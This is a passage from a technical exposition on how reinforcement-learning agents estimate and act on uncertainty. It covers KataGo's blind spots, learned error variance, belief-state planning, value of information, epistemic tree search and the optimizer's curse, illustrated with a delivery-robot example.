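The transformer row matters most for ensembles. The transformer learned only from games against itself and had a different architecture, yet it made the same kind of mistake. It lost 2.5% of its games to the original opponent, which nobody had adapted to it. Tseng and colleagues think a likely cause is self-play, in which a program practises only against an opponent that reasons the same way and so rarely explores such positions. They also found an unrelated blind spot. In certain positions, KataGo gives away two stones and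 then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. It does this even though one of the network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

In an interview published in March 2026 by Go Magic, a website about the game, Wu said that the added examples have taught KataGo to judge the vast majority of the formerly misjudged positions correctly, but that the underlying research problem is still unsolved. The size of the loop, the number of eyes and liberties, and the state of the neighbouring groups can combine in too many ways for examples to cover them all. Added examples therefore fill the gaps that somebody has already found, and a low uncertainty estimate doesn't show where the remaining gaps are.

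### Models too simple for the task

KataGo's network could probably have learned to judge loops if its games had contained enough of them. But no amount of data helps when a model is too simple to represent the pattern. Suppose a door is open every morning and locked every afternoon, and the robot gets a reward of 10 if the door is open and 0 if it is locked. The robot's model receives the time of day but can store only one number per door. After a thousand trips, half of them in the morning, every member of the ensemble predicts 5, so the spread is zero even though every prediction is off by 5.

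*Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) calls this "model inadequacy", meaning that no setting of the model's parameters can express the function that produced the data. Only a more expressive model removes the error. More data wouldn't reduce it, so it isn't epistemic uncertainty as defined earlier. It isn't aleatoric either, because the door follows a fixed schedule.

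Abbas and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 points from the curve y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x), with x between −1 and 2. A network with three hidden layers fitted the curve well, and an ensemble of such networks had a large spread only outside the training range, as it should. Networks with a single hidden layer couldn't follow the whole curve and made errors inside the training range. Their ensemble's spread didn't reliably reflect those errors, and neither did dropout or ensembles with fixed random priors.

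What did reflect them was a learned error variance. The network has a second output, σ²(x), which predicts how large its squared error will be, and training minimizes

(y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x) + ½ log σ²(x)

where μ(x) is the ordinary prediction. The first term penalizes a small σ² where errors are large, and the second penalizes a large σ² everywhere. If the squared error near some input averages 25, the total is lowest at σ² = 25. The training rule that Singh found in the walking robot's code lacks this property, since it always favours σ = 0. At the morning-only door, the learned variance would settle at 25 while the spread stayed at zero.

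This method was designed for random noise, but it also detects a model's inadequacy, because a pattern that the model can't follow affects its errors in the same way as noise. However, the door with the electronic coin toss also has a learned variance of 25, so the variance doesn't show whether a bigger model would help. A planner can treat the two doors alike if it only has to avoid relying on bad predictions, but an engineer deciding whether to buy a larger computer needs to tell them apart.

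### Selective planning

Abbas and colleagues then used the learned variance to decide when an agent should rely on its model. They tested this on Acrobot, where the agent swings a simulated two-jointed arm up to a target height. The agent trained its value estimates partly on short simulations with a learned model. Models with 64 or 128 hidden units could speed up learning, but models with 4 or 16 could ruin it.

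In the selective version, each simulation length h gets a weight proportional to

exp( −total predicted variance over h steps / τ )

where τ sets how sensitive the weights are. The experiments used τ = 0.1. If one simulation has a total variance of 0.1 and a longer one has 0.3, the shorter one counts e² times as much, or about 7.4 times. With these weights, even the model with four hidden units made learning faster than it was for an agent with no model.

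When the weights came from an ensemble's spread instead, the agent did about as well early in training, but its performance collapsed later, presumably because the members had converged on similar wrong parameters. A further experiment supports this explanation. As 20 networks with four hidden units each were trained as an ensemble, their spread became a worse guide to the true error, while the learned variance became a better one. Combining the two worked best throughout. More data can therefore make an ensemble's spread less trustworthy when the model is too simple.

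The learned variance is itself a prediction, trained on errors the agent has already made. Where the agent has no experience, the variance is as much a guess as the value. It can also be high because of uncertainty that hardly affects the value. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. An agent walks down a hallway and wins a prize if a status light is at full brightness when it arrives. The model can't reliably predict the light from its current brightness alone, so it is uncertain about the light at every step. The light hardly affects the value in most places, but the learned variance was still high, and the agent made almost no use of its model.

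A variance computed over predicted values avoids that problem, but it can shrink even when the model is no less defective. In the hallway, two small lamps come on when the agent has won. The model gives each lamp an independent one-in-three chance of being on, so it predicts the prize with a probability of 1/9. A second version of the task differs only in having ten lamps, which lowers the predicted probability to 1 in 59,049. The model's basic defect is the same, but the variance, which is proportional to p(1 − p) for an event with probability p, is about 5,800 times smaller. Agents that estimated this variance from 10 or 40 simulated runs did worse in the second version than an agent that didn't plan at all.

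Talvitie and colleagues replace the variance with the range between the lowest and highest values the model allows, however improbable. An outcome with a 1 in 59,049 chance widens the range as much as one with a 1 in 9 chance. Agents using this range outperformed the agent without planning in both versions. The ranges tend to be too wide because the calculation assumes every quantity can reach its extreme at the same time. In neural networks, the excess builds up from layer to layer, and the agent becomes overcautious.

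### Signals from outside the value estimates

Designers can add other sources of information, but each helps with only some gaps in knowledge. Richer features help when the evidence is in the image but training discards it. In CoinRun, the comparison policy that received the image could respond to misplaced coins, so an agent that preserved this information might notice the change. Richer features would help less in Go. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in two positions that differed by a single stone, which closed or broke a loop. The activity was similar in layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. The network's features reflected the loop, but its win estimate was still wrong.

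Another approach is to ignore the agent's predictions and watch for unusual inputs. Trinh and colleagues tried this with Deep SVDD, a method that learns to map the training observations into a small sphere and scores new observations by their distance from its centre. It did barely better than the action-based triggers when applied to the raw screen, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better when applied to the agent's internal features, but only about as well as random asking, and its requests had no apparent connection with the coin. An input detector has no information about which changes matter, so it may flag a freshly painted door and miss a small "stairs" sign.

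Larger changes are much easier to detect. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, April 2026) tested a simulated walking robot that acts from video. After training, Zhao made the robot's torso several times heavier. The detector compared new video with video of normal walking, using a separate network trained to predict its own representation of future observations. At a threshold that gave 5% false alarms, it caught more than 95% of cases at every torso weight, including weights not used to calibrate it. The detection score was at least 0.99, and results were similar for a simulated running robot.

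Unlike a coin, a heavier torso affects the whole body's movement in every frame. It also made the walking robot fail almost completely, with a score of about 26, compared with above 900 after some milder changes to the robot's physics. The detector may have been responding partly to the failure itself, much as the CoinRun agent asked for help at the far wall. Other changes were harder to recognize. When Zhao weakened the robot's actuators to 0.3 of their normal gearing, its score fell to about 63, but a simpler detector in the same system classified 46% of the observations as normal.

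The detector also revealed little about what had changed. Eight methods for separating familiar torso weights from new ones had detection scores between 0.48 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Detecting a change also didn't help the planner find a better action. Penalizing unusual plans failed because the planner had no good alternative, and retraining the controller made it worse with the normal body. Zhao's best method learned a separate correction for each known type of change and added it to the controller's action. This raised the score by 5 to 8 points, from about 26.

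More varied ensembles, with separate networks or random priors, can expose gaps where their members generalize differently. The Go results suggest that changing the architecture isn't enough if every member learns from the same kind of experience. Tseng and colleagues recommend more diverse training, for example by developing a population of strategies instead of a single self-playing program. An ensemble that included KataGo networks from before and after the repairs would presumably disagree about many looped groups, but only because somebody had already found the problem and added examples of it to the training data.

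None of these methods would warn the robot that builders removed the floor behind a familiar door last night, because neither the past data nor the current image shows this. The robot could find out by calling the porter, but its uncertainty estimate would not prompt it to.

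## What a planner should do with uncertainty in principle

Even if an agent's uncertainty were exactly right, the agent would still have to decide how to respond to it. Suppose a new door is either always open or always locked, and the robot correctly gives each possibility a probability of one half. Choosing the door gives a reward of 10 if it is open and 0 if it is locked, while choosing the corridor always gives 6. The robot can also call the porter, who knows whether the door is open, but calling reduces its total reward by 1.

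For a single delivery, the door is worth 5 on average, so a planner that compares averages takes the corridor, which is worth 6. An optimistic planner adds the spread of 5, scores the door at 10 and tries it. A pessimistic planner subtracts the spread, scores the door at 0 and takes the corridor. None of these planners considers calling the porter, which is the best choice. If the robot calls, half the time it learns that the door is open and earns 10, and otherwise it takes the corridor and earns 6. That averages 8, or 7 after subtracting 1 for the call.

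If the robot has more deliveries to make, trying the door can earn more on average than taking the corridor. Suppose there are n deliveries in total. If the door is open, a robot that tries it first earns 10n. If the door is locked, the robot earns nothing on the first delivery and 6 on each of the others, for a total of 6n − 6. The average is 8n − 3, which is more than the corridor's 6n when n is at least 2. But suppose the risk is a stairwell instead of a locked door, and rolling into it ends the run. The robot then earns either 10n or nothing, and the average of 5n is less than the corridor's 6n for every n.

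| First action | One delivery | n deliveries, bad door is locked | n deliveries, bad door ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, and keep to it | 6 | 6n | 6n |
| Try the door | 5 | 8n − 3 | 5n |
| Call the porter | 7 | 8n − 1 | 8n − 1 |

### Planning over beliefs

A planner can get all these answers from one rule, without treating uncertainty as a special case. It has to include the agent's beliefs in the state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, presents the standard version, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. A state in this process combines the physical situation s with a belief b, which assigns a probability to each environment the agent might be in. Each action can change both, because the agent updates b by Bayes' rule after observing what happened. The optimal value obeys a Bellman equation of the usual form:

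V(s, b) = maximum over actions of [ expected reward + γ × average of V(s′, b′) ]

A robot has two deliveries to make, with no discounting. The last delivery is worth 10 if the robot knows the door is open, and 6 if it knows the door is locked or still doesn't know. Trying the door first therefore yields 10 + 10 if it is open and 0 + 6 if it is locked, an average of 13. Taking the corridor first yields 6 + 6 = 12. The planner tries the door first because 13 is higher, and that total already includes the benefit of finding out whether the door is locked.

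Many planners instead keep the belief fixed while they plan. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that planning over beliefs includes the value of learning, whereas planning with a fixed belief evaluates a policy under a single set of probabilities. With a fixed belief, the robot expects 5 from the door on every delivery, so it takes the corridor. This teaches it nothing about the door, so it makes the same choice the next day.

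According to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), an agent with a low discount factor γ also has little reason to explore, because it gives little weight to future benefits. Suppose the robot's deliveries never end and a bad door is only locked. Trying the door first is then worth (5 + 3γ)/(1 − γ), and taking the corridor is worth 6/(1 − γ), so the robot should try the door only if γ is above one third.

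### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the best average total the agent can achieve if it learns the answer before acting, minus the best it can achieve without being told. For a single delivery this is 8 − 6 = 2, so the robot should give up at most 2 to make the call. For two or more deliveries with a lock, it is 8n − (8n − 3) = 3, however large n is, because the robot would lose only 3 on average by finding out for itself. With a stairwell, it is 8n − 6n = 2n, so over a hundred deliveries the call is worth 200. Over many deliveries, asking is therefore worth far more when the agent can't safely find the answer by trial and error.

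*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) applies the idea to information the agent already has. It splits the optimal value into the value of opportunity, which is what the physical state would be worth under the agent's initial beliefs, and the value of information, which is what the agent's experience has added. With ten deliveries left and a lock, the robot's initial value is 77 if it can't call. Learning that the door is open raises this to 100, and learning that it is locked lowers it to 60. The value of information is therefore +23 or −17, which averages to 3, the same figure as before.

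By this definition, information that can't increase the return has no value. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of an agent watching a television that flips channels at random. Each picture is hard to predict, so an agent rewarded for finding surprises may watch forever, but the pictures don't help it increase its return.

This is why the variance of a value is the wrong trigger for seeking information. The earlier example of a possible bonus paid on every route had high variance and no effect on the choice. For two actions, the relevant quantity is the difference between their values, D. For a single choice:

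value of information = average of max(D, 0) − max(average of D, 0)

With the door and the corridor, D is 10 − 6 = 4 or 0 − 6 = −6. The first average is 2, the mean of D is −1, and the result is 2 − 0 = 2. If D has the same sign in every possible environment, the answer can't change the choice and the formula gives zero. The following cases all have two equally likely possibilities:

| Untried action pays | Safe action pays | Variance of the untried action's value | Value of information |
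|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 0 | 6 | 25 | 2 |
| 10 or 0 | 12 or 2, depending on the same fact | 25 | 0 |
| 5 or −35 | 6 | 400 | 0 |
| 7 or 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.5 |

An agent that asked whenever the variance exceeded 10 would ask in the first three cases, though only the first of these justifies a question. It would not ask in the fourth, where asking is worthwhile if the penalty for a question is less than 0.5.

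An ensemble can estimate this quantity if the agent compares the actions within each member before averaging. In the first example, the networks' estimates were 12, 11, 13, −6 and 5 for the door, and about 5 for the corridor. If the robot considered the five networks equally likely to be right, going through the door would yield 7 on average. Learning which network was right before choosing would raise the average to 9.2, so that knowledge would be worth 2.2. The whole gain comes from the network that outputs −6, the only one that values the corridor above the door. A separate spread for each action would lose this information, because it doesn't show whether the two values rise and fall together.

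*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes an older rule that adds an estimate of this kind to each action's average value. The estimate counts a gain only where knowing that action's value perfectly would change which action looks best. The estimate for the door is 2, so the door scores 5 + 2 = 7 and the corridor scores 6. Choosing the door is a mistake if there is only one delivery, because the robot finds out what is behind the door only after committing to it. The rule assumes that the agent will have a later chance to use what it learns.

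### When the best action is best in no possible world

If the robot knew the door was open, it would go through, and if it knew the door was locked, it would take the corridor. Calling would waste 1 in either case, but it is the best action when the robot doesn't know whether the door is open. Thompson sampling would never call, because it acts on one randomly drawn possibility at a time. An ensemble whose members each vote for the action they consider best wouldn't call either.

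*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) examines the same problem in agents that train on a limited set of situations and then meet new ones. In one example, a zookeeping robot has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on the map. In new zoos, looking through the windows is better if the robot misreads more than 5% of the maps.

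The robot can see the whole map but doesn't know how to read it reliably, so it is in the same position as if the location were hidden. Ghosh and colleagues formalize this as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state. In the epistemic version, the hidden part is which environment the agent is in. Each run takes place in an environment drawn from those consistent with the training data, in proportion to their probability. If the agent's initial probabilities are right, a policy's average return in this problem equals its expected return in the new situation.

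The best policy for such a problem generally has to remember what has happened during the run, even if the agent can see the entire physical state. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which an agent had to name the item of clothing in a photograph. It lost 1 point for every wrong guess and could guess up to 20 times. A DQN agent trained on 10,000 images always gave the same answer to the same picture, so when its first guess was wrong, it repeated the mistake until it ran out of guesses. An agent that tried labels from most to least likely did much better on new images, though both did equally well in training.

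Suppose the agent thinks a picture is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. An agent that guesses "shirt" and then, if that is wrong, "coat" loses 0.2 points on average. An agent that always says "shirt" loses nothing if the picture is a shirt and 20 points if it is a coat, an average of 4. If the agent can't remember its previous guesses, it should choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. It then says "shirt" two thirds of the time and loses about 0.8 points on average.

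But adding randomness everywhere doesn't work. In another example, the agent descends a tree of left and right turns, and the goal is at either the far left or the far right of the bottom row. An agent without memory should pick a side at random at the top and then keep turning the same way. If it also turns at random lower down, it almost never reaches either end of a deep tree.

To apply the theory, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of 200 game levels and penalized each for differing from a combined policy, which kept any action that at least one of the four favoured. On new levels, the combined policy scored higher than a standard agent in three of four games and about the same in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, training worsened the standard agent's performance on new levels but not the combined policy's. They acknowledge that the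 four policies only very roughly approximate the agent's beliefs, and the method captures the benefit of randomness but not of memory.

### The cost of exact belief planning

The obvious objection to planning over beliefs is that it takes too much computation. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* counts up to |S|ᵗ reachable combinations of physical state and belief after t steps, where |S| is the number of physical states and every state can lead to every other. With 100 states and ten steps, that is up to 10²⁰ combinations. *Better Optimism By Bayes* calls the exact solution intractable even for tiny state spaces, because beliefs can vary without limit and predicting each step requires averaging over all the environments the agent considers possible.

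Sampling makes the problem more manageable. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes a tree search that draws one complete environment from the agent's beliefs at the start of each simulation and uses it throughout. The tree has a separate branch for each history. The branch "tried the door and found it locked" includes only simulations in which the door is locked, so its average value reflects what the robot would have learned. The program never has to apply Bayes' rule during a simulation, and its choices converge to the optimal ones as the number of samples grows without limit.

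Each simulation must keep the same environment throughout. If the program redrew the door's state at every push, the door would open at random each time instead of having a fixed but unknown state. Trying it would then reveal nothing useful, and the planner would always take the corridor.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, applied the approach to agents that train on a fixed data set. Their simplest test had two slot machines and 100 plays. The data covered only the first machine, which paid out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always played the first machine. An agent trained on many plausible versions of the second machine tried it briefly, then stuck with whichever machine seemed better. The second agent earned slightly less than the first when the unknown machine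 was worse, and much more when it was better.

For simulated robots, they used an ensemble of 100 models and a policy with memory. Without a penalty for uncertainty, the agent tended to overestimate values. Long simulations reduced this problem because they depend less on the value estimate at the end. A simulation stopped only when the ensemble's disagreement exceeded the highest level found in the data. Lowering this limit to the 90th percentile reduced the average score on 12 data sets from 80.1 to 22.5.

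The method had the best average score on 7 of 33 data sets. It was among the best on 5 of 11 low-quality data sets, but on only 3 of 15 higher-quality, narrow ones. Memory contributed less than the theory might suggest. Without it, the average fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on one group of walking and hopping tasks and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on another. The agent was tested on these tasks in the environment that had produced the data, so it may have had little to discover. But in the four mazes where the method worked at all, removing memory reduced the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

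Training such agents still takes a lot of compute, and *VariBASed* (2026) tries to make it scale by combining learned beliefs with a sampling-based planner.

### What the prior leaves out

The other main objection concerns the prior, the probabilities the agent starts with, and a faster computer wouldn't remove it. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *value of information four examples* explains that decision analysis usually makes a "small world" assumption that the model is complete and unbiased. Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee depends on a similar assumption, that the true environment was drawn from the agent's prior.

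Suppose the robot has 100 deliveries to make, and the door may lead to a stairwell that would end the run. If the robot is 99% sure the door is safe, calling the porter is worth 6, minus 1 for the call itself, so it should call. If it gives the stairwell a probability of zero, calling is worth nothing. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because it multiplies the existing probability by the strength of the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. The five networks that all rated a stairwell at about 12 put the robot in this position, so even a better planner using the same beliefs would go through the door.

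A prior can also make an agent give up on something good. Suppose the door is either open or just locked, no porter is available, and the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that the door is open. Over 100 deliveries, trying the door first would score about 2 points less on average than taking the corridor, so the robot never tries it. If the door is open, the robot misses out on 400 points and never finds out. Never trying the door is still optimal given the robot's beliefs, because trying it would usually gain nothing in buildings of this kind. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* makes the related point that learning algorithms can come close to the Bayesian optimum without ever finding the best policy for their actual environment.

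### What simpler rules have to replace

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent that will keep learning after release should explore when the expected benefit of resolving its uncertainty outweighs the downside of exploring. They accept that some caution may still be necessary, and that in practice one has to use an ensemble in place of the full set of beliefs.

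Most agents use a substitute that takes less computation. A common one, described in *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025), is to freeze the belief during planning and add a bonus for uncertainty to the reward. Lidayan and colleagues interpret such bonuses, and penalties for risky behaviour, as corrections to values that the agent would otherwise misjudge. A bonus can make up for ignoring the value of information, and a penalty can make up for overestimating the value of a dangerous state.

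We can calculate the size of that correction for the robot. Suppose it compares only the average reward for the next delivery, which is 5 for the door and 6 for the corridor. With ten deliveries and a lock, trying the door first is worth 77 in total. The corridor would earn 54 over the last nine deliveries, so the door's score should be 77 − 54 = 23, which requires a bonus of 18. With a stairwell, trying the door first is worth only 50, so its score should be 50 − 54 = −4, which requires a penalty of 9. The average reward for the next delivery and its spread are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on those two numbers can't give the right correction in both. A designer also has to know whether the agent could recover from a mistake and how long it would have to use what it learned.

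## Planning that seeks uncertainty and planning that avoids it

In the first example, five value networks rated the new door at 12, 11, 13, −6 and 5. Their mean is 7 and their spread is about 7.1. The corridor is worth about 5. An optimistic planner that adds the spread to the mean scores the door at 14.1 and goes through it. A pessimistic planner that subtracts the spread from the mean scores the door at −0.1 and takes the corridor.

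Luis and colleagues built an agent that maximizes the average value plus λ times the estimated standard deviation. They make λ positive when the agent can explore and negative when it has to learn from a fixed data set, and change little else. Rules of this form are popular because they need much less computation than planning over beliefs.

### Optimism and sampling

An action's upper confidence bound is a number that its true value has only a small probability of exceeding. An agent that always takes the action with the highest bound gains something whether the action turns out well or badly, provided it survives. For example, a robot that tries a door either finds a shortcut or collects data that lower the door's bound, so it chooses something else next time.

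This reasoning requires that the bound lies above the true value and falls as data come in. Suppose the door is worth 10, the robot's estimate is 4, and the corridor is certain to be worth 7. With a spread of 4 and a multiplier of 2, the door's bound is 12, so the robot tries it and finds the shortcut. If the robot understates the spread as 1, the bound is 6 and it takes the corridor. Corridor trips provide no data about the door, so the robot never corrects the mistake. An explorer that overstates the spread usually just wastes some trips, as long as it doesn't fall down a stairwell on one of them.

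Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on one randomly drawn value function, avoids the multiplier. If the robot draws one of its five networks at random, it has a three in five chance of drawing one that rates the door at 11, 12 or 13, and it then goes through. The method still depends on the spread of the estimates, because the robot would never go through the door if all five networks rated it at 4.

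Luis and colleagues compared the two approaches on small grids. One was Deep Sea, the descending grid from the section on computing uncertainty, where the only large reward requires moving right at every step. All their optimistic agents learned faster there than an agent that sampled a complete plausible environment and followed its best policy. The other grid had seven connected rooms, and the agent started in the middle one. There was a small reward at the starting point, another in the left-most room and a large one in the right-most room. An optimistic agent that used their variance equation lost much less reward there than the sampling agent. An optimistic agent that used the plain variance of the ensemble did much worse than the one that used the equation, because its larger estimates took more episodes to shrink. The size of the uncertainty estimate therefore mattered even where optimism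 was the right approach.

### Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search

Tree search programs have long used upper confidence bounds, but for a different kind of uncertainty. In Monte Carlo tree search, the planner runs many simulations from the current state. Each simulation follows the tree down to a new state, adds that state to the tree, estimates its value, and passes the discounted total back to every action on the path. A common rule for choosing which branch to follow, called UCT, takes the action with the highest

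q(s, a) + C √(2 log N / n)

q is the average result of the simulations that took the action, n is the number of those simulations, N is the number of simulations through the state, and C is a constant. The second term shrinks as the planner simulates an action more often, even though simulation provides no real experience. If the value network wrongly rates the far side of the door at 12, ten thousand simulations will return values close to 12, and the planner will treat that value as known.

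*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) added the missing uncertainty. Its method, EMCTS, extends AlphaZero and MuZero, two Google DeepMind programs that combine tree search with learned values. AlphaZero is given a correct model of its environment, while MuZero has to learn one.

When EMCTS adds a state to its search, it stores the variance of the predicted reward for getting there and the variance of the state's estimated value. It then passes the variances back along the simulated path as the uncertainty Bellman equation does, multiplying the variance from later steps by γ² at each step and adding the variance of the reward. For example, if γ is 0.9, the new state's value has a variance of 25, and the reward for the last step has a variance of 1, then the variance one step back is 1 + 0.81 × 25 = 21.25.

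Many simulations pass through the same action, so the planner has to combine their uncertainties. The same networks produce all the estimates, so the errors may be the same each time. EMCTS therefore averages the standard deviations. If 100 simulations each have a standard deviation of 4, the combined standard deviation is also 4, whereas it would be 0.4 if the errors were independent. Oren and colleagues prove that this average is never too small if the individual standard deviations are right.

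The new selection rule adds this average, σ, with a multiplier β:

q(s, a) + βσ(s, a) + C √(2 log N / n)

With β = 0, this is ordinary tree search. With a positive β, the search favours branches that lead to unfamiliar states, even if those states are many steps ahead. Oren and colleagues suggest that a negative β could make the search avoid such states, but they tested only exploration.

They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an action's best achievable value is at most the maximum, over all policies, of its value in the agent's model plus 1/√δ standard deviations. For 95% confidence, the multiplier 1/√δ is about 4.5, which is large because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for error distributions of any shape. The theorem assumes that the agent knows where each action leads, that its reward estimates are right on average, and that each untried step has the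 largest variance its reward could have.

If the stated standard deviations are five times too small, 4.5 of them equal only 0.9 true standard deviations. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees nothing within one standard deviation, so the theorem no longer provides any confidence. The bound can then lie below the true value of the best action, and an agent that relies on it may never try that action. The backup rule can also understate the variance, because it assumes that errors in the rewards and in the final value are independent. Adding standard deviations instead of variances does not require that assumption, but it usually overstates the uncertainty.

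The theorem also fails for agents like MuZero that learn to predict where actions lead, because the value is not a linear function of those predictions. Oren and colleagues propose treating everything after the first unfamiliar step as maximally uncertain, but their main MuZero experiments worked without doing so.

On Deep Sea, the researchers compared EMCTS with ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero, and with agents that estimated uncertainty the same way but didn't search over it. Ordinary AlphaZero solved only the smallest grid, in a single run whose initial random data happened to include a successful path. EMCTS needed fewer steps than the agents that estimated uncertainty without searching over it. Of five MuZero runs without that search, two solved the 40-by-40 grid and none solved the 50-by-50 one. EMCTS with AlphaZero also solved a 50-by-50 version with noisy rewards. In that version, the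 reward averaged 1 at the goal and 0 at a decoy in the opposite corner, both with a standard deviation of 1.

The second test was to write programs in SUBLEQ, an assembly language with a single instruction, so a program is just a list of memory addresses. With 16 addresses and up to ten entries, there are about a trillion possible states. The agent received a reward of 1 for a program that passed all the test cases and 0 otherwise. The easier task, negating positive numbers, has a known solution of two entries, which means searching about 256 possibilities. The harder one, copying the input to the output, has a known solution of six entries, or about 16 million possibilities. Averaged over 15 runs, EMCTS solved the harder task in far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero.

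The speedup depended on how "unfamiliar" was defined. One version counted visits to the complete state, including the program written so far. Another counted only the example input and output before and after running the program, which directed the search toward entries that changed the result. The second version found a correct program much earlier. These experiments measured uncertainty with visit counts or a learned measure of novelty, so they support the method of passing uncertainty through a tree, but they don't test whether an ensemble's spread is a good enough measure of uncertainty to use with it.

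### Weighting simulations by their expected error

A planner can also use uncertainty to decide how much each simulation should count. The KataGo project's methods document describes such a rule for its Go program, whose blind spot for looped groups was discussed earlier. The network estimates who is winning and predicts how wrong that estimate is likely to be in the short term. It is trained to predict the squared difference between its short-term value prediction and an average of the search's values over roughly the next six turns. It makes a similar prediction for the score.

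The search then weights each simulation roughly in inverse proportion to its predicted error. Suppose one simulation ends in a position with a 60% chance of winning and a predicted error of 0.05, and another ends at 40% with a predicted error of 0.20. A plain average is 50%, while weights of 4 to 1 give 56%. KataGo adds a small constant to each predicted error so that no single simulation can dominate the average. The weights also replace the visit counts in the exploration formula, so a simulation with a high predicted error counts as less than a full visit.

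The predicted error is low in calm positions, rises when a fight breaks out, and falls again once the fight is settled. The method appeared in KataGo's June 2021 release, along with a change that makes the search explore more where simulated results vary widely. Combined, the two changes made the program about 75 Elo points stronger than the previous version, or about 50 points stronger than that version when well tuned. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of games. The document has no separate figure for the weighting.

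This weighting can't correct the looped-group mistakes, because the error prediction is trained on the search's evaluations as if they were correct. When the network and the search both keep rating a doomed group as safe for many turns, the measured error is small, and the network learns to predict a small error. The method works well for mistakes that a few more moves would reveal.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

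Searching makes caution necessary even when every estimate is right on average. A robot that looks two steps ahead, with ten actions at each step, compares 100 plans and picks the one with the highest estimate. If every plan is worth exactly 0 and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1, the robot overestimates the plan it picks by about 2.5 on average. If it looks three steps ahead, it compares 1,000 plans, and the average overestimate rises to about 3.2.

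*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for smaller numbers of options, from 0.56 standard deviations for two options to 1.54 for ten, and gives a short proof that applies to any unbiased estimates. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best plan's, which averages zero.

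The effect is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest, or when the errors rise and fall together. For example, if two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time when the errors are independent, but only 50% when they are identical. People often overlook the effect. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from a decade of one management journal. All but two used an estimated model to predict how well a learned policy would do, which tends to exaggerate the policy's benefit because of this effect.

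Subtracting the same penalty from all 100 plans would make the robot's forecast more realistic, but it wouldn't change which plan the robot chooses. A penalty helps when some plans are more uncertain than others. For example, suppose one of the 100 plans is a familiar route that is certain to be worth 2. Without a penalty, at least one of the 99 unfamiliar plans looks better than 2 about 90% of the time, so the robot usually gives up the 2 points and gets nothing in return. Subtracting one standard deviation from each estimate reduces the rate of this mistake to about 13%, and subtracting two reduces it to about 0.3%.

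Smith and Winkler instead recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate toward the prior average, the value the planner expected beforehand. If true values vary across plans with variance τ² and the errors have variance σ², the planner multiplies the estimate's distance from the prior average by τ²/(τ² + σ²). When the variances are equal, an estimate of 2.5 against a prior average of 0 becomes 1.25. Choosing by the corrected estimates removes the expected disappointment if the probabilities are right, but Ben-Haim asks where a planner would get those probabilities.

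Both remedies depend on knowing how large the errors are, and searching also undermines that knowledge. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0. The planner's errors have a standard deviation of 3 for ten of them and 1 for the other 90, but it states a spread of 1 for all of them. On average, the best-looking of the 90 appears about 2.5 too good, and the best-looking of the ten about 4.6 too good. Subtracting twice the stated spread lowers both by 2, so their order stays the same. The planner then picks one of the ten plans whose errors it understates about nine times out of ten.

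A pessimistic planner therefore tends to choose the plans whose uncertainty it has understated most. This can happen even when its uncertainty estimates are well calibrated on average, as in the example, where 90 of the 100 stated spreads are exactly right. Searching through more plans increases the risk, because a longer list is likely to include worse understatements.

### Pessimism when the data are fixed

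An agent that learns from a fixed data set can't test a plan and discover that it is worse than it looked. Its training also repeats the optimizer's curse at every update, because each target uses the estimated value of an action that the agent chose for its high estimate. Ranking actions by a lower confidence bound, the estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty, makes the agent less likely to choose actions that the data don't cover.

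MOPO, a method from 2020, applies the penalty to individual steps. It learns an ensemble of models from the data, trains the agent in simulations from those models, and subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from each simulated reward. Luis and colleagues describe this uncertainty as the largest standard deviation that any member of the ensemble predicts for the next step. It estimates noise in the outcome, not disagreement between the members. In the walking robot's model that Singh tested, the equivalent output was close to zero, so a penalty based on it would have had almost no effect.

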